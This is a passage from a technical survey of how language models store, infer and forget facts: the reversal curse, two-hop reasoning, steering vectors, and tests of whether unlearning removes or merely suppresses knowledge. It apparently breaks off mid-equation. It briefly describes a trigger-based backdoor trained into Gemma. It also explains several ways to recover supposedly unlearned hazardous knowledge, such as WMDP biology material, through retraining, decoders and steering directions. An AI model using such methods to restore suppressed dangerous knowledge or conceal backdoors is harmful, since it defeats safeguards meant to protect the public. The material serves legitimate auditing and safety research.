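A model that links facts easily will also link unrelated facts. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained five open models on sentences about invented people. For a fifth of the people, the sentences gave two facts, such as the city they lived in and the language they spoke. For the rest, the sentences gave only the city, and the researchers tested whether the model would supply the language. Some pairings were sensible, such as living in Paris and speaking French, and others were arbitrary, such as a person's country and the programming language they use.

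The researchers ranked ten possible answers by the model's probability, with the top answer at rank 0. With real pairs of city and language, the right answer had an average rank between 0 and 0.13. With arbitrary pairs, the answer that fit the pattern averaged below rank 2 in 17 of 20 combinations of model and pairing, while a random order would average 4.5. Four people per group with both facts were enough for the models to learn the link. Fine-tuning can thus give a model false beliefs that no training example states.

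Huang and colleagues explain this with a one-layer transformer. In their model, the matrix that turns the attended information into an answer is a product of two learned matrices, W_O W_Vᵀ. A version that learns the product as a single matrix fails to make the inference, although it can represent everything that the factored version can. Gradient descent on two factors tends towards the product with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which favors solutions that reuse a few directions. Roughly, storing "lives in Paris" and "speaks French" along one shared direction gives a smaller norm than storing them separately for each person. When the model learns that someone lives in Paris, it then also predicts that they speak French. The theory concerns implications between pairs of facts, and does not directly explain how a model infers a city from thousands of distances.

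Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for an explanation in the activations of Gemma 3 12B, Google's open model. They reran the locations and functions tasks and added one in which the model learns always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one. They trained a LoRA add-on in a single layer so they could isolate its effect at each token, measured as the layer's output with the add-on minus its output without it. They recorded this difference for 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson and the Battle of Trafalgar.

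The differences almost all lay along the same line. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was usually close to 1 in absolute value. The researchers then removed the add-on and used a single fixed vector v instead, changing the activation h to

h′ = h + v.

This reproduced much of the behavior, though less reliably than the add-on. When trained from scratch on the same examples, v generalized as well as LoRA or better in the locations, functions and risk tasks.

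They hypothesize that the model already represents the hidden concept, and that many of its circuits use this representation. For example, pretraining gave the model a representation of Tokyo, which the circuits that answer questions about countries, food and distances all use. Moving the activations for "City 76881" towards something those circuits treat as Tokyo improves the distance predictions and lets the model answer the other questions too. The hypothesis would also explain why GPT-3.5 preferred Istanbul to Ankara, if its existing representation of Istanbul was easier to reach.

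### How far the single vector reaches

The description "one constant vector" needs a qualification for the locations and functions tasks, because the researchers added the directly trained vector only at the tokens of the code name. They had therefore decided in advance where it should act, which ordinary fine-tuning has to learn. In the risk task, they added it at the last token before the answer, whatever the prompt contained.

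The result also depends on training only one layer. With LoRA on every layer, Gemma did not generalize at all on the functions and locations tasks. Training a single layer worked for a range of layers, but in the Tokyo example only around layer 15. Wang, Engels and colleagues suspect that training one layer helps by avoiding overfitting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generalized after OpenAI's fine-tuning procedure, whose details are not public, so the Gemma experiments cannot show that the same mechanism was at work in those models. Nobody in these studies tried a fixed vector on the coins, parity or mixture tasks. The mixture task would be the most informative because it has no code name at which to add the vector.

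In a backdoor task, the researchers trained Gemma to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a vector at the same position every time was enough to produce this behavior almost perfectly on new examples, probably because it changed what the model's attention picked up from the trigger. The model could not report that it had a backdoor, but LoRA failed at this too, so the failure does not show that a vector is too simple to make a model report its backdoor.

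Success with a vector is weaker evidence about inference than it first appears, because single vectors can have large effects in other settings. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that training one vector at one layer recovered a substantial fraction of the improvement that full fine-tuning brings on reasoning benchmarks. Perhaps much of fine-tuning redirects abilities the model already has, and inferring a hidden fact is one case of this. A result by Betley and colleagues (2025) is consistent with this idea. A model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in general as if it came from the 19th century, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026).

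### What the base model reveals

Suppose an auditor has the model that learned City 50337 and its base model, but not the training data. On ordinary prompts, neither model would connect a five-digit code with Paris, so comparing their sampled answers would not reveal the link. The comparison might reveal side effects of the training, however. After the parity training, the models often answered with an integer where a question called for True or False. This would suggest to an auditor that the training had involved zeros and ones, but it would not reveal the value of any variable.

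If the auditor asks about City 50337 directly, the two models are easy to tell apart, because the untrained model usually refuses to answer and the fine-tuned one usually names Paris. But the auditor has to know what to ask. Someone who had guessed the format could try all 100,000 five-digit codes, but trying every six-letter function name would take about 309 million queries.

Comparing next-token probabilities helps with the coins, where the preferred answers were identical but the probabilities differed. The auditor would still need to know the coin's name and the right question to ask.

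An auditor could get around this by examining activations, because the add-on in Gemma pushed them in the same direction even on the Trafalgar passage. The auditor could then find the direction without guessing the topic, as long as the push on unrelated text is large enough to detect. Cosine similarity does not measure the size of the push. Finding the direction also may not reveal what it represents. Wang, Engels and colleagues multiplied the vectors by the model's output matrix to see which tokens they promoted, a technique called the logit lens. For the model trained to choose safe options, the top tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. For Tokyo, they were fragments such as "teger" and "URI".

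Comparing the Tokyo vector with known concepts would probably not work either. For the functions task, the researchers subtracted the activations for the code name from those for the real concept, such as "divide_by_four", to get the vector one might expect training to find. The trained vector had very low similarity to it, and training runs with different random seeds produced different vectors. Many directions seem to make the model treat a code name as the same concept, so an auditor cannot look the direction up in a list.

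An auditor could instead use the model to interpret the vector. Adding the vector to the base model is enough to bring out the inferred fact, so the auditor could add it at the tokens of any placeholder name and ask the model what the name refers to. This should be easiest when fine-tuning has changed only one layer, as in these experiments, and harder when it has changed all of them.

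## Why does a stored fact answer one question and not another?

GPT-3.5 could work backwards through the functions it had inferred, but there is no such rule for reversing facts about particular people and things. A model can learn such a fact well enough to answer one question about it and still fail another that anyone who knew the fact could answer.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented celebrities. Some training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The researchers wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the original order, and then asked the model new questions in both directions.

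| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given Daphne Barrington's description, the model failed to name her and assigned her name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Training on a much larger dataset did not help, nor did adding facts about other celebrities stated in both orders. However, models easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so they do not lack the necessary logic.

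Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" raises P(description | name). By Bayes' rule,

P(name | description) = P(description | name) · P(name) / P(description),

so a consistent set of beliefs would usually raise the reverse probability too. But a language model computes each of these probabilities with its own forward pass, and the training loss does not force them to agree. It only penalizes errors in predicting what comes next, and in these sentences the name never comes next after the description.

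Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model family with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a test where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the problem by also training on reversed text with the names left intact. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found nearly equal accuracy in both directions once a model had seen facts in both orders.

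These remedies may just teach the model the two directions as separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that fix reversal and found little evidence that a single representation serves both directions. Their probes and distance measurements suggest that the model stores the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. An auditor should therefore ask in both directions, except for facts such as "Paris is a city", which do not hold in reverse.

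Pretrained knowledge seems to have the same gap. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is more tentative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

### Reciting a text without being able to answer questions about it

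A model can also fail when the question runs in the same direction as the training text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, in that order. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

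With one biography per person, a model predicted the text with over 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. Larger models and different fine-tuning settings did not fix this. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%. Accuracy was 41% with new wording but no shuffling, and 70% with five shuffled versions of the same sentences.

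Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear probes to find out where the models stored the facts. They ran each model on a biography and tried to predict all six facts from the activations just before each fact appeared. With one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it was right almost always. The model had learned to predict the employer from the name together with the birth date, university and everything else in between, so the name alone was not enough. The name was sometimes enough for the birth date, which always came straight after it, and the model answered 33% of birth date questions correctly. When the biographies varied, the probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

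A second probe used only the person's name, and its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. Reading activations at the name would therefore have missed the same facts that the model failed to give when questioned. Those facts could be recovered by giving the model the text it had memorized and letting it continue.

These were tiny models trained only on biographies, and the result overstates the problem for models pretrained on the web. Adding 100,000 people with varied biographies to the training data raised accuracy on people with only one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about people in the second group had not changed. The models apparently learned from the varied examples to attach facts to names.

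Fine-tuning can still teach a web-pretrained model facts that it recalls for only some questions. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA and Gemma models on narrative text, and the models then handled simple questions but did poorly on reversed and two-step ones. Zhao's *From Style to Facts* found that facts generalize much better from question-and-answer training data than from documents. This puts synthetic document fine-tuning at a disadvantage, which may be one reason varied documents matter so much for it.

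The link between linear probes and usable knowledge also appears in recent models. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, built new facts on facts already stored in models. For example, they assigned the label "crab" to Europe and "zebra" to Asia, then fine-tuned a model to connect Paris with "crab" without mentioning continents. A model that uses its stored knowledge of continents should then also connect Munich with "crab".

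Across 70 such relations, models did better on new examples when a linear probe could more accurately read the original fact, such as the continent, before fine-tuning. The correlation was r = 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. The model's accuracy at stating the original fact correlated less well with success on new examples, at 0.63 to 0.74. These are correlations across relations, so they do not prove that a linear representation causes the generalization. They do suggest that a probe can show better than a correct answer whether the model can generalize from a fact.

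### Joining two facts

Some questions need two facts that the model learned separately. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model has to recall that Russ's spouse is Hay and then where Hay was born. This is called a two-hop question, and Hay is the bridge entity.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such chains of invented facts. For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. They tested the models on the other 243.

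The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two models where the researchers could measure it, the loss on the correct answers was about the same as on randomly shuffled answers, so the next-token probabilities did not favor the correct answers either.

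Writing out the steps works because it puts the bridge entity into the text. Once the model has written "Hay", the remaining question is the one it saw in training. This helps only if the model can recall each fact in the direction the steps require. A two-hop question that starts with a reversed fact will probably fail even with written reasoning, because the model cannot produce the bridge entity.

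One possible explanation for the failure is that a transformer runs through its layers only once. If the model stores Russ's marriage in a later layer than Hay's birthplace, it retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the city. If that were the whole problem, the model should still succeed on about half the chains, where the facts happen to be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues also forced the facts into the right order by training different layers on each, but this did not help.

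The same researchers named this failure the "two-hop curse", but the current version of their paper narrows the claim. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts linking invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and asked about properties of the real things, such as Scala's release year. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It knew only about 65% of the facts about the real things, so 20% is nearly a third of what it could have achieved. When both facts were invented, it also scored above zero if they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. GPT-3.5 likewise combined a newly learned fact with an old one when it chose a local dish for City 50337.

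### Why the second lookup fails

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, offer a general account of when a model can use a new fact. Their example is a model that learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and correctly answers that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. They divide the work between three kinds of component, which may be attention heads or MLPs:

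- Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights.
- Upstream components process the question into a query that retrieves the fact.
- Downstream components turn the retrieved fact into the answer, here from Tokyo to Japanese.

Fine-tuning on one sentence about John Doe only has to change the informative components, which store the fact. The model must already have learned the upstream and downstream components in pretraining. On this account, the model fails to answer a question if no upstream component directs the question to the stored fact, or if no downstream component can use the retrieved fact.

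Where the model stores the fact also matters. Feng and colleagues found that models can learn facts in both early and late layers, and that the two kinds generalize differently. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* copied selected weights from a fine-tuned model into its pretrained version and found that the model can retrieve a fact either while reading the subject's name or only at the last token before the answer. A fact retrieved only at the last token would be enough to answer a direct question, but it would probably come too late for the model to look up a second fact that depends on it.

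Two 2026 studies locate the failure in different places. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch on single facts and on two-hop questions that used only some of them. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in the two-hop training questions, and always failed otherwise. In both cases, the lower layers correctly found the bridge entity, which links the two facts. But when a model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into output, so this training never teaches the upper layers to look up a fact starting from a bridge entity. Extra training that gave the upper layers the missing facts as activations improved the results substantially.

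*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) traced the failure to the bridge entity, which links the two facts needed to answer a two-hop question. Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a new citizenship for a person, and then asked for the new country's head of state. The models recalled the changed facts 97–100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. With their original facts, they answered 51–54% of the same questions correctly.

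Shi then compared two activations. One, h, comes from the fine-tuned model at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". The other, e, comes from the base model when it reads the name of the new country in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". The distance between them is

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the second lookup finishes reading the bridge entity, the distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after. The model could say "Japan" when asked about the person's citizenship, but its activations at that layer were no closer to Japan than before. When Shi replaced h with e and changed nothing else, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting an unrelated entity did not raise accuracy this way. When Shi trained models with an extra loss term that pulls h towards e, Qwen's accuracy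 rose to 71%.

The two explanations are compatible. Shi's second facts came from pretraining, so the models already had components that could use a bridge entity, and the new fact only had to reach them in a form they could use. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, those components were missing for some facts. When Balesni and colleagues taught their models two invented facts, both problems may have been present, which would explain why those models did worse than models that needed only one new fact. Shi's result also suggests why Balesni and colleagues failed when they trained the activations directly. They pulled the bridge activation towards the word the model would write or its input embedding, and the second lookup uses neither.

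Neither explanation is settled for large models. Zhang and colleagues proposed reusing the same layers in a loop, so that the second lookup runs on the layers that learned the single facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained their own looped models and found that they could learn two-hop questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When the models were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy on these questions rose and then fell, even though they still recalled both facts.

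Larger models still have this problem with facts learned in pretraining. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with written reasoning turned off. The table lists these results beside the earlier ones, though the questions differ between studies.

| Where the two facts came from | Models | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both from fine-tuning, in separate documents | Four models, including GPT-4o (Balesni and colleagues) | Chance |
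| One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | Llama 3 8B (Balesni and colleagues) | About 20% |
| One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters (Shi) | About 30% |
| Both from pretraining | The same three models (Shi) | 51–54% |
| Both from pretraining | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron (*ImplicitHop*) | 37–64% |
| Both in the prompt | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron (*ImplicitHop*) | At least 94% |

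### What a failed question shows

A fine-tuned model that fails a question could not retrieve the fact from that wording, in that direction, with that much room to reason. The failure helps predict behavior, since a model that cannot connect Lena Hart with Japan's head of state is unlikely to act on the connection when it has to answer at once. But the failure is poor evidence that the fact is missing from the weights, and an auditor who needs to know whether the fact is there has to try other wordings, directions, and amounts of reasoning.

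The easiest ways to check whether a model holds a fact it did not give when asked are to ask in the reverse direction, let the model reason in writing, and give it the opening of a document like those it may have trained on. Only the last would have worked on Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography models, where even fine-tuning on thousands of questions did not make the facts available. If any of these methods draws out the fact, the model holds it. If they all fail, the fact is more likely to be absent, unless the model was deliberately trained to suppress it.

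Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model helps to interpret a failure, but if only the base model answers a question correctly, the fine-tuned model may not have forgotten the fact. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that fine-tuning on little-known facts can teach a model to ignore the name in a question and give a plausible generic answer, even when its weights encode the right one.

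Choosing the right input still matters when looking at activations. Shi's fine-tuned models output the new citizenship almost every time, but comparing their activations with the base model's at the bridge entity would have shown no movement towards the new country.

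## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only suppress it?

A model that fails a question may still hold the answer, and this is harder to rule out when someone has trained the model to fail. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge, such as the text of a book, a person's private details or information about weapons. Removing the material from the pretraining data and training a new model is the surest alternative, but it is usually far too expensive.

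### How the methods work

Unlearning starts from a forget set, which contains the knowledge the developer wants to remove. Most methods also use a retain set of material that the model should handle as well as before. In the table, L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary training losses on those two sets, p(y) is the probability the model gives to an answer y, and h(x) is its activation on a text x at a chosen layer. The subscript 0 marks the model before unlearning.

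| Method | Loss that training minimizes |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −L_forget |
| Gradient difference | −L_forget + α L_retain |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | −log σ(β log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − β log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)]) |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | (2/β) log(1 + [p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)]^β) |
| Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) | ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖² |

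Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign of the loss flipped, so each step makes the forget set less probable. Because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, the process has no stopping point and can ruin the model's general ability. Gradient difference adds the retain loss, weighted by α, to prevent this.

DPO, a preference method, trains on pairs of answers, where y⁻ is the true answer and y⁺ is a replacement such as "I don't know". The loss falls as the model comes to favor y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than it did before unlearning. NPO drops y⁺ and only makes y⁻ less likely. Its gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient times 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r = p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻) is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. This factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely, so training eases off on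 answers that it has already made unlikely. Developers usually add a retain loss to these methods too.

RMU trains on the model's activations rather than its output. When the model reads text on the forbidden topic, training pushes its activation at a chosen layer towards c·u, where u is a random direction fixed in advance and c sets the length. The target is the same whatever the text says, so the later layers receive something close to noise. On other text, training keeps the activation where it was. RMU comes from the researchers who built WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

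Some developers train the model on replacements for the information they want it to unlearn. Eldan and Russinovich replaced the distinctive content of the Harry Potter books with generic text. Developers can also train a model on wrong answers, which is similar to implanting false facts with synthetic documents.

A model can score well on any of these losses and still have the fact in its weights. Each loss depends only on the model's output or, in RMU, on its activations at one layer, so learning not to use a fact lowers the loss just as well as removing it would.

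### Retraining on independent facts

To tell removal from suppression, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the model's weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if

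I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The unlearned weights should be no different, apart from chance, from what they would have been if the organization had started a year later.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They unlearn a set of facts, split the set at random into two parts, T and V, then retrain the unlearned model on T and test it on V. If unlearning only taught the model a general habit of withholding these facts, retraining on T should break the habit and bring back the answers in V too.

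This works only if the facts in T don't help a model infer the facts in V. For example, the dataset includes the facts that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980, and knowing one doesn't help with the other. But if T contained the fact about Juan Carlos and V included a question about when Franco died, a model could work out the answer from its retraining, and a high score on V would not be evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning. To avoid such overlaps, Deeb and Roger cut 3,260 WMDP questions down to 785, removing near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill.

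Earlier relearning tests did not have this safeguard. Lynch and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned the "Who's Harry Potter" model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series. Afterward, its ability to continue passages came close to that of the original Llama 2. Some of that ability probably survived unlearning and some may have been newly learned, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

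Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with four-way multiple-choice questions, 628 in T and 157 in V, so that the test did not simply repeat the format of the unlearning data. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Their measure is

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after retraining).

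For facts from pretraining, which covered the years of historical events, general exam questions and the WMDP questions, the recovery rate was above 88% with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, the model still did well on the historical years after retraining.

Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that knows nothing would still have a recovery rate of about 28% if the original model scored 90%. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on random birth years of invented people and then unlearned those. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was under 35%, which is not far above guessing, but after RMU it was still high. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so T did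 not reveal the answers in V.

Facts learned in fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, perhaps because fine-tuning makes shallower changes that training can more easily reverse. Deeb and Roger suspect this, but they tested it on only one dataset, and the result depended on how they built that dataset. In an earlier version, some invented names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the facts. When Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the facts after those same two unlearning methods.

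They also checked the test on a model designed to keep the facts after unlearning. They fine-tuned only the first half of the layers on the birthdays until accuracy reached 98%, then froze that half and applied gradient difference to the second half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy dropped to 35% on the forget set and was 82% on the retain set. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forget set back to 83%. So the test can detect suppression even when a model suppresses facts about some people and still gives the same kind of fact about others.

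A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the model's weights, retraining on T might not recover V. The test also suits isolated facts better than skills, because an ability like writing code is hard to divide into independent pieces.

### Probing and patching the unlearned model

The retraining test requires access to the weights, but its evidence is still the model's answers. Other researchers have looked for the missing knowledge in the activations, using the model before unlearning as a reference.

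Lynch and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer of the "Who's Harry Potter" model and of the original Llama 2, using 1,239 two-option trivia questions. When the wrong option was easy to reject, the probes were about equally accurate on the two models, and more accurate than the original model's own answers. When the wrong option was more plausible, the gap between the two models was noticeable but fairly small. The researchers also tried probes that find a direction without labeled answers. Those were less stable, and on the harder questions they were barely as accurate as the models' ordinary answers.

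The easy questions are weaker evidence because their wrong options were less related to Harry Potter, so a probe might succeed by detecting which option belongs in the books. The harder questions require more specific knowledge, and on those the probes on the unlearned model were still more accurate than the original model's answers.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to locate what unlearning had changed. Their starting point is the view of a layer's MLP as a store of facts. Its output is

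M = m W_V, with m = f(W_K x).

The rows of W_V are "value vectors", which hold the stored content. The coefficients m depend on the input x and set how much each value vector contributes to the output. Unlearning could damage the stored content, or it could change the coefficients and leave the content intact. It could also change what the attention components pass on.

Hong and colleagues unlearned ten familiar concepts in each of LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, including Harry Potter and the Olympic Games, with DPO or gradient difference. They then put one component at a time back to its state in the original model, over five layers at once, and measured how far the model's logits returned to the original ones:

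score = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error of the unlearned model).

A score of 1 means that the logits match the original model's, and 0 means that restoring the component had no effect. Restoring the value vectors scored less than 0.001 at every layer in both models. Restoring the MLP coefficients in only the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more. Restoring attention scored above 0.3, mostly through its effect on later coefficients. When Hong and colleagues held the coefficients fixed, attention contributed at most about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo.

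Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods change how the model retrieves its knowledge, not the knowledge itself. The value-vector result fits that conclusion, though it would also be near zero if the coefficients no longer activated the restored vectors. The coefficient result needs more caution because the coefficients come from a run of the original model, which knows the answer. In the last layers they are also close to the output, so copying them in may supply part of the answer. The result does show that the unlearned model's late value vectors still work as they used to, but those vectors might only help turn an answer into words. Hong and colleagues did not copy the same coefficients into a model that never learned the concept, which would be a useful check.

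### When a probe finds nothing

Linear probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, but retraining brings back most of the accuracy, so poor probe results alone don't show that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a probe detects information in activations and can miss information in the weights. RMU trains the model to produce activations close to noise when it processes text about the forbidden topic, so a probe can extract little from them. The weights that could produce the answer may be intact but unused.

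Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a more demanding readout. For each layer, they trained a copy of the matrix that turns the model's final activations into logits to produce the forgotten answers directly from that layer's activations, keeping the rest of the model frozen. They trained each copy on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the remaining 20%. They used three benchmarks: TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors; MUSE-News, which is based on BBC news articles; and the biology part of WMDP, with the questions rewritten to require free-form answers.

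On all three, the decoders recovered more than appeared in the models' outputs. For example, one MUSE question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, which was 2005. Models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders at layer 28 of the same models, a few layers before the end, all gave 2005.

RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's original multiple-choice questions to 31.2%, against 41.6% and 42.5% for two preference-based methods, but the decoders recovered substantially more knowledge from it than from the other two. Like a linear probe, these decoders are linear maps from activations to logits, but the two have different tasks. The multiple-choice probe has to rank a few options at one position, and a small disturbance can change the ranking. The decoder produces a whole answer, one token at a time, and a judge model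 can give credit for a partly correct one.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why the output may look clean when the activations are not. The final activation R becomes logits through a matrix W. Suppose that there is a direction v such that moving R along v adds the same amount to every logit. The softmax cancels a constant added to all logits, so the next-token probabilities do not change at all, and anything the model stores along v is invisible in them. More generally, let ε be the largest amount by which a unit step along v changes any logit beyond such a common shift. With S for the sensitive content, Z for the next token and C for the preceding text, they prove that

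I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S), while I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²).

Here μ_S is the average position along v for a given content, N(μ_S) measures how spread out those positions are, and τ² is the variance of the noise along v. The left-hand bound goes to zero with ε, but the right-hand bound does not depend on ε. So a model could hold knowledge that no comparison of next-token probabilities at that position would find, however precise the comparison. The theorem does not show that unlearning methods put knowledge in such directions. The decoders are meant to test whether they do.

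### Did the decoder find the facts or learn them?

A decoder for LLaMA2-7B has about 131 million entries (32,000 × 4,096), compared with 4,096 for a probe that reads off a single property. Testing on held-out questions keeps it from succeeding by memorizing the answers, but those questions must also be independent of the training ones, for the same reason as in the retraining test. TOFU has 20 questions about each author. If the split was random by question, the decoder was trained on about 16 questions about each author and tested on the other four. Someone who has read 16 facts about a novelist can make a fair guess at what kind of books the novelist writes. In the WMDP test, a decoder trained on biology answers may also have learned to write text that a judge finds partly right.

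Measuring how much knowledge remains after unlearning requires training the same decoders on a model that never learned the forget set and subtracting their performance there. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare their unlearned models with the model before unlearning, which gives an upper reference point but no lower one. Their results make it likely that the activations still carry some of the knowledge, but cannot show how much.

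Their proposed fix builds the decoders into training. Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS) minimizes

L_f + α L_r − (β/k) L_p,

where L_f is the NPO loss, L_r is the retain loss, and L_p is the total loss of the best decoders that one can train at k chosen layers. The minus sign means that the model improves when even the best decoders do badly. PARS takes two to three times as long to train as NPO alone.

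The next table gives MUSE-News scores before and after a relearning test, in which the researchers fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Lower scores are better. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and SAM is a version designed to withstand relearning.

| Model | Verbatim text, before | Verbatim text, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
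| Before unlearning | 56.3 | n/a | 63.7 | n/a |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS holds up best under relearning, a different kind of test from the one it trained against. But the table also shows a weakness of relearning tests that use the forgotten material itself: they can add knowledge as well as recover it. After relearning, the SimNPO model reproduces the articles better than the model did before unlearning (78.9 against 56.3), so relearning must have taught it something.

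Forgetting under PARS is also less complete than Reisizadeh and colleagues claim in their introduction. They describe "perfect" forgetting on TOFU and a 61% reduction in verbatim recall compared with SAM. But their reported TOFU score falls only from 26.7 to 13.0, and verbatim recall is 26.8 against SAM's 41.3, a 35% reduction. When 64 replies to the same TOFU question were sampled and searched for the answer, the score fell only from 84.3 to 73.7. Repeated sampling therefore recovers much of the information missing from a single reply, without access to activations, though 64 attempts also leave more room for lucky guesses.

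### Undoing unlearning with one direction

If unlearning teaches a general habit of withholding, that habit might correspond to a direction in the activations, and the direction should be similar whichever facts the model unlearns. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They fine-tuned the models on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then unlearned two of them (1%), mainly using DPO with answers like "I don't know". In Qwen, this lowered the score on English questions about the two authors from 93 to 3.

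They then went back to the fine-tuned model and unlearned other authors, separately. For questions about those other authors, they subtracted the fine-tuned model's activations from the newly unlearned model's, which gave a direction g for each layer. In the first unlearned model, the one that no longer answered about the original two authors, they changed the activations at a few neighboring layers to

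h′ = h − α‖h‖g,

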